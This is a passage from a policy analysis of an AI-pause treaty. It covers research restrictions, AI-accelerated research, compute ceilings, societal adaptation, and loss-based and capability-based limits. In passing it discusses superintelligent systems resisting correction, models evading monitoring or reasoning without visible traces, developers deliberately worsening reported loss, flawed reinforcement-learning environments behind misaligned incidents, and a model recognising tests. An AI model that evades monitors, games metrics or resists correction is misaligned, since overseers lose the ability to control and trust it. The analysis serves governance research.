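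The draft treaty covers general-purpose training methods that would greatly raise a model's abilities or cut the compute it needs. It also covers training spread across unmonitored sites, methods designed to stay under the FLOP thresholds, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient designs for them. People could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robotics.

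A division of the treaty authority would sort the restricted work into two groups. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let officials monitor it. Nobody could do "prohibited" work, and governments could not fund, host or teach it, or let anyone publish it.

The list of approved methods for supervised training runs (10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP) supports the ban by stopping developers from using new techniques in the largest runs the treaty allows. It also helps inspectors detect secret research, because an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code means somebody has been working on it.

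The list has gaps. Nobody checks the code for runs below 10²² FLOP, where most of Barnett's innovations began. A developer who used only approved algorithms could also gain a great deal by choosing or generating better text. Inspectors may examine the training data, but they would find an improved mixture of text harder to recognise than a new algorithm.

### Watching the researchers

The restrictions are easier to enforce because few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Their estimates widen quickly with the definition:

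| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Each government would create an agency, or empower an existing one, to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

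Scher and colleagues would combine penalties with incentives. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They expect most AI researchers to want to obey the law and stay employed, so ending funding and publication would already discourage many of them.

That expectation is plausible, because much of the field's progress depends on people sharing results and building on one another's work. But the effect on *g* is unknown, because no government has tried to stop research that so many companies profit from and so many people already know how to do.

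### What the restrictions would cost

Scientists would lose the freedom to study and discuss a large part of computer science. A lecturer could break the law by teaching a prohibited method, and a student could break it by publishing one. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

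American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is still unclear whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

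AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because private companies and universities developed modern AI in public, while governments largely created and funded nuclear weapons research and kept it secret. Encryption is a closer comparison. Until 1996, the United States used its arms-export rules to hold back the private development and use of encryption, on which ordinary commerce now depends.

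Scientists have also restricted their own research before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for research that combines DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments. They could expect to resume much of the work once they understood the risks better, whereas the AI halt might last for decades.

The boundaries would be hard to draw. The draft's definition depends on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", and gives no numbers. A better way to train protein models might work equally well for language models. Making a model cheaper to run in hospitals may also make it cheaper to train. Researchers who could not tell whether their work was restricted would have reason to avoid the whole area.

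Dean and Larsen (2026) met a similar problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* when they designed a way to audit how much compute AI companies use to make models more capable. They concede that such work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases, so they count everything that has any positive effect on capabilities, including safety research that also improves them. That rule is tolerable for dividing up a company's chips, but as a criminal law it would forbid a great deal of harmless work.

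Verifying what governments do would be hardest. A state that wanted to cheat could move its best researchers into a classified programme and report that they had retired or changed fields. To prevent misconduct by interviewers, the draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews, but a scientist is unlikely to expose a secret project in front of an official from the government that runs it. The auditors would also visit only selected organisations.

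A research group is also easier to hide than a data centre. It needs a few dozen people and, if Barnett's sample is a guide, a handful of chips. Its results would fit in a short document. Whistleblowers would be the best protection, but they are least likely to come forward where speaking out is most dangerous.

### When AI does the research

Research restrictions act on people, so they slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on human work. In autumn 2026, the strongest evidence that AI had begun to replace some of that work came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

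Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

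METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

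In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, separate from the compute used to train its final models. Allowing for such an increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that limit research compute.

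Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI multiplies researchers' work. Models improve through both training compute and better methods, so if overall progress has doubled without extra compute, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the multiplier is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

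Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It nevertheless allows a rough estimate of how AI assistance would interact with a treaty. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose *g* would be 3 with the old amounts of both. The table shows *g* after each has changed, before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it.

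| Research compute | A tenth of the labour | The same labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | 3 | 49 |
| Cut tenfold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

A ban that drove nine out of ten researchers from the field would lower *g* from 3 to 1.4, but AI that made the remaining researchers ten times as productive would return it to 3. Cutting research compute a hundredfold would hold *g* to 1.6 even with ten times the usual labour. As AI makes research labour more abundant, slowing progress depends more on limiting compute and less on limiting people.

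The exponents are guesses, and the formula probably fails for very small amounts of compute. It predicts almost no progress for a group with 16 chips instead of hundreds of thousands, yet the transformer was trained on eight chips that were much slower than today's. The 49 is also too high, because it assumes that ideas stay as easy to find as they were. Cotra's own estimate is that ten times as much labour now speeds up progress only two- to threefold.

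AI still does some research work badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, and one of the tasks was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. That is true of part of the work of making training more efficient, since a researcher can measure whether a change lowers the loss, but not of choosing which line of research to pursue. For now, skilled people remain a bottleneck, and a treaty could still slow progress by restricting them.

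A treaty would also stop companies from training stronger AI systems to do AI research. Cotra notes that each improvement takes more work than the last, so AI has to multiply labour by more and more just to sustain a faster pace. If a halt fixed AI's abilities at their current level, the acceleration should fade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, could be less than a year away if the trend continues. A halt before then would prevent this, which is the worst case for the treaty.

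The timing matters because the draft lets people keep using models that exist when it takes effect, so any help those models give researchers would remain available, including to people breaking the rules. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Because Anthropic's models are closed, a treaty could require the company to refuse to give researchers this help, but that would not work for a model that anyone can download and run on 16 chips.

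Governments would need to know how much research AI is doing before they could decide how strictly to limit it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job on their chips, publish every two weeks the share that goes to improving capabilities, and let outside auditors check it. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

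Such audits would let an authority restrict research compute at the large companies, where most of it is. They would not cover a small group with its own chips, and such groups are the reason for restricting people.

### From chips to people

Research restrictions would reduce the number of chips that governments have to watch. In the earlier model of cluster sizes, ignoring growth in chip production, the number of clusters above the limit rises 243-fold in ten years at *g* = 3 and about 8-fold at *g* = 1.5. But governments would have to interview between 5,000 and 70,000 researchers, follow their careers and judge their publications.

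This part of the burden would also grow. AI that can carry out experiments would let people with much less training look for better methods, and millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge. If they became able to do the work, an authority that had begun by interviewing the staff of a few companies would have to watch a population too large to interview, or monitor what everyone asks AI to do.

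## Does the dangerous level of capability stay fixed?

The danger ceiling has to fall at the full rate of efficiency gains only if the dangerous level of capability stays where it was when negotiators chose the threshold. That level can change, because how dangerous a model is depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A model that can break into most banks in 2026 is less dangerous in 2031 if the banks have repaired their software by then.

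A small change to the earlier formula allows for this. Let *h* be the factor by which the compute needed for a dangerous model would grow each year if training methods stayed the same. The ceiling becomes

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ × (*h*/*g*)ᵗ

If the dangerous level stays fixed, *h* is 1 and the ceiling falls by a factor of *g* each year. If defences improve so fast that *h* equals *g*, the ceiling can stay where it is. At *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, the ceiling takes about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, compared with about four years at *h* = 1. If the dangerous level falls, *h* is below 1, and at *h* = 0.5 the same drop takes 2.6 years. Nobody has measured *h*, and it almost certainly differs from one danger to another.

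### How defences could raise the level

Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders, who reach dangerous capabilities first, could use the time before others catch up to build defences. For example, they could have a strong model find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the biggest spenders' lead in quality shrinks, they can run many more copies of their models.

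In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to anyone who wants it. Toner argues that trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach forever would become ever more invasive and less effective. It would be like controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

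Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into defensive software and plan for recovery after a large attack. Against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of new models or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

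*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence prevents the initial damage, and remedy limits the damage that follows. To counter terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, police could cooperate across borders to find and prosecute them (avoidance), the grid's operator could fix flaws in its software (defence), and hospitals could install backup power (remedy). Each measure raises the ability an attacker needs to cause a catastrophe, without limiting anyone's training compute.

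Some definitions of danger already depend on society's defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes thresholds from AI companies' safety policies. Under one, a model is too capable at hacking if it would give a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of compute a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. If utilities improve their security, the same model may no longer meet that threshold. Under another, a model is too capable in biology if it would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. DNA screening could stop a model from meeting that threshold, but better vaccines could only reduce the deaths.

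Adaptation takes time, however. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

### Software flaws as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain essential software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. This was a deliberate attempt to use an adaptation buffer.

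Finding software flaws proved easier than fixing them. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's progress report from May 2026, says that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Organisations that repaired their own code did so quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

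Repair was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 9.8% had reached a maintainer. One record listed 202 as fixed and another listed 421, so at most 1.6% of the total had been recorded as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the counts come from Anthropic. The backlog is probably less alarming than its size suggests, because the model overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. It rated 91.5% of one set as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

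AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on narrow hacking tasks and found that the best openly downloadable ones matched closed models released four to five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. By convention, researchers wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, so a four-month lag leaves users about one month to install the fix. If that lag had held for Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded an equally skilled model by August, when maintainers had not yet heard about most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

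Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a model of such head starts. A head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. If each group has a constant chance per year of finishing, the probability of success is

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the defenders' rate, *λ* is the attackers' rate and *τ* is the time until release, in years. Commey's baseline has attackers needing about 1.05 years on average. Suppose defenders need six months. They then win 58% of the time if the release comes after eight months, and 42% if it comes after four. Defenders who need two years, as a utility with old equipment might, win 13% of the time with a four-month head start. These are illustrations, since Commey's rates are assumptions, but they show that faster repair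 can matter more than a longer delay.

Attackers have been slower to benefit so far. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to build an exploit (a working method of attack) for a previously unknown flaw. Google found the exploit first and may have prevented a large-scale attack. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Researchers know of attacks on only 1,363 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), but a single flaw in a critical system could be enough for a catastrophe.

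Patches also carry risks. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes AI software that automates the work of turning patches into attacks. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after a patch is released than before. Rushed patches can also break systems, and The Straits Times quotes security experts who consider them a likely factor in the outages that hit banks, airlines and offices in November.

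Anthropic expects software to end up far safer after a dangerous transition. deSouza (2026) makes the same forecast for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. Both companies sell security tools, but the forecast is plausible because developers can use the models to check code before releasing it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that *h* is above 1 for browsers, cloud services and other software with well-paid engineers. It might be close to 1 for old machines in hospitals and power stations, where attacks could do the most harm.

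### Where defenders fall behind

Attackers probably have the advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A cure also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, while a pathogen spreads by itself.

Defenders still have some advantages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds that how much a model helps an attacker depends heavily on the attacker's expertise, access to a laboratory, and the screening of DNA orders. The same models also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and disease monitoring. But the review's priorities include benchtop machines that let people assemble dangerous sequences from fragments, and AI that helps them evade screening. Both would weaken screening, the main barrier that makes adaptation possible in biosecurity.

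A treaty creates another problem, because freezing the frontier also keeps defenders from getting stronger models. Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep using existing models, so defenders could still search for flaws with the best model trained before the treaty. Suppose that model took 10²⁶ FLOP. By the earlier calculation, the owner of an unsupervised cluster of 16 H100s could match it after 4.8 years at *g* = 3, or after 1.8 years at *g* = 20. After that, only people who break the law would have stronger models. Defenders could still run more copies, which helps in searching millions of lines of code but much less in making a vaccine.

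An effective ceiling also prevents the first step of adaptation. The buffer begins when a company trains a model with a new ability and learns what attackers will soon be able to do. If the treaty stops everyone from training that model, governments have to prepare for an ability nobody has observed. They do get more time to deal with existing abilities. Hospitals and utilities could spend years replacing old equipment while no stronger models appeared, instead of the four months they have in today's market.

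Much depends on who obeys the restrictions. Commey shows that they can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model, copy one through its public interface or use a foreign equivalent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls, cites the British cyber security agency's view that defenders must adopt AI at least as fast as their adversaries do. A country that obeyed a treaty would find that hard if its rival was cheating.

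Adaptation helps least against loss of control. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for buffers, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues propose measures against a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human approval or remove an AI system that decides badly. These measures work only if people can still correct the mistake, and they could not adapt afterwards if a superintelligent system successfully resisted correction.

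Better ways of controlling AI could still raise the dangerous level of capability, since a model is less dangerous if its developer can reliably control it. But these methods protect the world only if every developer uses them, whereas a repaired power grid is safer whoever attacks it. Pilz and colleagues add that even if the leading companies recognise an uncontrollable model and refuse to deploy it, falling compute requirements make it more likely that someone else will eventually build one.

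### How the level could fall

*The Closing Window* also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help build a more harmful one. Its dangerous level is therefore the lowest from which a developer could reach catastrophe, which may be far below the level that causes it. Barnett thinks companies have an especially strong incentive to build models that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design weapons.

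This lowers *T*₀ once, when governments recognise it, but does not by itself make the ceiling fall faster afterwards. The size of the drop also depends on how many chips the model would have for experiments. A system that could replace leading researchers might be dangerous in a large data centre but make slow progress on 16 chips.

Modifying models can lower the dangerous level repeatedly. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. A training ceiling cannot undo those downloads, though a limit on post-training may slow people who want to improve the models. If the estimate of *g* includes gains from post-training, it already covers some of this effect, so a treaty authority should not count it twice.

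Specialised models are a harder case. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of what Scher and colleagues would let anyone use without permission. If a similar tool could help design a pathogen, a general compute ceiling would already be too high to stop it.

Society can also become easier to harm. As companies build AI into their operations, attackers get new targets. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google has documented attacks on the supply chain of AI software. A security adviser quoted in The Straits Times said that banks had used AI to cut costs and built up technical problems that now make rapid change harder to manage. Some attacks would do more harm to a hospital that can't work without AI than to one that runs on paper. How much this offsets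 better security is unknown, but dependence usually grows over years, which is slow compared with most estimates of *g*.

### Which dangers need a falling ceiling?

The table sorts the dangers by how far adaptation could replace a lower threshold.

| Danger | Can society raise the dangerous level? | What the ceiling would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Yes, as fast as owners install repairs | Fall slowly or stay put, after a risky transition |
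| Engineered pandemics | Partly, over years, through screening and faster vaccines | Fall at nearly the full rate until those defences work |
| Automated AI research | Very little | Start lower, then fall at the full rate |
| Loss of control over a superintelligence | Only if developers learn to control it beforehand | Fall at the full rate |
| Gradual reliance on AI decisions | Yes, through rules on where AI may decide | Nothing, since the harm comes from how people use models |
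| Specialised biological models | Partly, as for pandemics | No general ceiling would be low enough |

For software, governments could measure *h* directly by running the same model every year against copies of real systems, with whatever repairs the owners had installed by then. If the model succeeded less often, the dangerous level would be rising. Testers could then estimate how many times as much training compute a model built with the old methods would need to regain the original success rate. That ratio would be *h*. Most current tests run new models against a fixed set of tasks, so they measure progress in AI rather than in defences. The yearly test should include the worst-maintained systems, because attackers will choose those.

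For pandemics, researchers could measure how far novices get with a model's help on harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work, with DNA screening in place. AI companies already run trials of this kind. Governments could also hold drills to measure the time from detecting a new pathogen to delivering a vaccine. If the drills took months but an outbreak would spread in weeks, the ceiling would have to keep falling.

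For automated research, the useful measurement is how much an older model speeds up a small group with few chips, and it should be repeated as post-training methods improve. If the speedup grew, the dangerous level of capability would be falling.

No comparable experiment exists for superintelligence, because a test that proved a system uncontrollable could itself cause the disaster. Developers could show that their methods control weaker models, but those methods may still fail on stronger ones. A government that takes this danger seriously therefore has no evidence to justify lowering the compute ceiling more slowly than algorithmic efficiency improves.

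A general-purpose model can pose several dangers at once, so a single FLOP threshold has to be set by the danger that needs the least compute. Suppose that attacks on software become catastrophic at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that defences improve fast enough to keep that level fixed. Suppose also that loss of control begins at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and that this figure falls threefold a year. The threshold could stay at 10²⁵ for 4.2 years, and would then have to fall threefold a year. If loss of control began at 10²⁵ instead, the threshold would have to fall from the first year, however much software defences improved.

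## What could limit dangerous AI without an ever lower compute threshold?

A FLOP threshold has to fall over time because each FLOP yields more capability every year. Researchers and companies have instead proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how large its developer is, or how a company divides its chips between research and customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposes a different approach called Plan A, which would let supervised development continue and try to keep it ahead of anything unsupervised chips could produce.

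Some of these limits would never need revising, so governments would not have to agree on each reduction in the threshold. But inspectors would still have to find the people who break the rules, and better algorithms keep increasing the number of people who are able to break them.

### Limits on pre-training loss

During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average, over a sample of text, of

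−ln(probability given to the token that did come next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, calculated as *e* to the power of the loss.

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

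Pachocki did not name a limit, but he expects transformative new abilities once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The company's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 six weeks later. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half.

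A loss limit absorbs efficiency gains because it measures the result of pre-training instead of the compute spent on it. Using the earlier rule for how prediction error falls with compute,

*L* = *L*₀ + *k*(*AC*)^(−α)

where *L* is the loss, *L*₀ is the floor that no model can get below, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute, and *k* and α are constants. A fixed limit on *L* fixes the product *AC*. If better methods triple *A*, a developer reaches the limit with a third of the compute, and nobody has to vote on a new number.

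机器之心 lists several other advantages of the measure from Pachocki's argument: it summarises broad ability in one figure, it does not reach a maximum as ordinary tests do, and developers can read it before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore stop a run at the limit, whereas test scores are available only once the model is finished.

However, companies can't yet compare their loss figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.51, so the second looks much closer to a limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests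 that a third party could build a shared set of texts for testing every company.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most damaging is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, with capability on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

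| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

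Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pre-training. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, but permitted nearly all the other progress until OpenAI's loss started falling quickly again in 2026.

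Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how quickly the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink at the end of a run, train for a second goal alongside prediction, or use a method that doesn't predict one token at a time. The finished model could be just as strong after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't object, because they don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

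Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, although the model may be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

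Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with very intense reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) on four models that it post-trained at about the same time. On a scale where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

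Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score. Monitoring could also become harder, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

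Larsen and colleagues add a problem that matters more for a treaty, which is that companies can keep finding better methods while a loss limit holds and not use them in large runs. If someone steals or leaks those methods, other developers can use them at once, and a company that breaks the limit can catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher.

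They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay is worth something and companies could amend a flawed standard. That is a reasonable case for an agreement among a few companies with auditors inside them, but a much weaker one for a danger ceiling. If 10²⁶ FLOP reaches the loss limit today, then at *g* = 3 it will take only 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.2 years, which about 116 H100s can perform in 100 days. Inspectors would have to find the same small clusters that a falling FLOP threshold would cover, because they can't determine a secret model's loss from power use and chip counts.

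### Thresholds on tested capability

A capability threshold applies when a model passes a test of what it can do. Companies already write such thresholds into their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for this, a company might have novices simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

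Efficiency gains don't weaken a capability threshold. A model that helps novices make a weapon fails the test whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²³ FLOP to train, and the test also covers improvements from reinforcement learning.

As MIRI argues, the test comes after training, when the dangerous model may already exist. Testing partly trained models would help, but scores can rise quickly. Anthropic's newest internal model scored 175.8 on the company's index in August 2026, and its successor scored 186.3 in November. A developer ten points below a limit could therefore cross it within about three months. To stop in time, the developer would need a margin at least as large as the biggest gain it might make between tests.

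How much the delay matters depends on the danger. If the danger is criminal misuse, a company can test a model before release and withhold it if it fails, although thieves might still steal it. If the danger is loss of control, the company may already be at risk when it starts using the model on its own computers.

To reduce the risk, Kaplan supports Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research, while evaluators test it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to 机器之心. Kaplan would combine broad capability scores with loss as an early warning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

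*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This rule doesn't require a test score, and it gives researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next. Auditors would have to know which model was doing each piece of work.

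They also describe a limit on risk itself, with independent assessors judging each company. Their example is a cap of 1% existential risk a month, which would still allow about 11% over a year. They consider this the best regime in principle because it rewards safer methods as well as slower progress, but they concede that risk estimates are subjective and that governments could abuse them or apply them badly.

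All of this assumes that developers submit to testing. A small group that trains a model in secret will not ask for an evaluation, and a failed test can't undo the damage once the group has copied the model. To prevent secret training, treaty enforcers would need to find every cluster that could train a model above the threshold, and the minimum size of such a cluster falls by a factor of *g* each year.

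### Rules for large developers

Governments could apply rules to companies above a certain size, regardless of how much compute their models use. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) explains why such rules might last longer. Businesses already try to reduce compute costs, and a rule that applies above a certain FLOP total gives them another reason to train efficiently. The American Dodd-Frank Act instead regulates banks according to how much capital they hold. Rules based on size also distort incentives, but companies generally want to grow.

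The essay predicted two ways for a compute threshold to fail. If governments raised it with the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies while smaller ones reached the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would eventually cover much of the industry. In 2026, however, most of Anthropic's released models stayed at or below that level. The essay was right about the incentive but assumed the leading models would keep needing more compute.

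It recommended amending existing laws, developing voluntary technical standards and improving safety testing, while keeping reporting requirements at the frontier. It justified this partly by the lack of obvious harm from advanced AI, an argument that was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

A rule based on company size can cover all of a developer's models, including internal ones, so officials don't have to decide whether to count a teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total. The regulator also has to deal with only a short list of companies that already keep accounts and employ lawyers.

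But spending is an even cruder guide to danger than compute. Anthropic's proposed federal rules set the spending test at $1 billion a year, which would buy 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2024 prices. A company with modest revenue could therefore stay exempt while training a model with far more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 releases used, and better methods let the same money produce a more capable model.

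### Caps on research compute

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the work that improves models instead of the models themselves. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then shift compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping the share of compute for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI systems.

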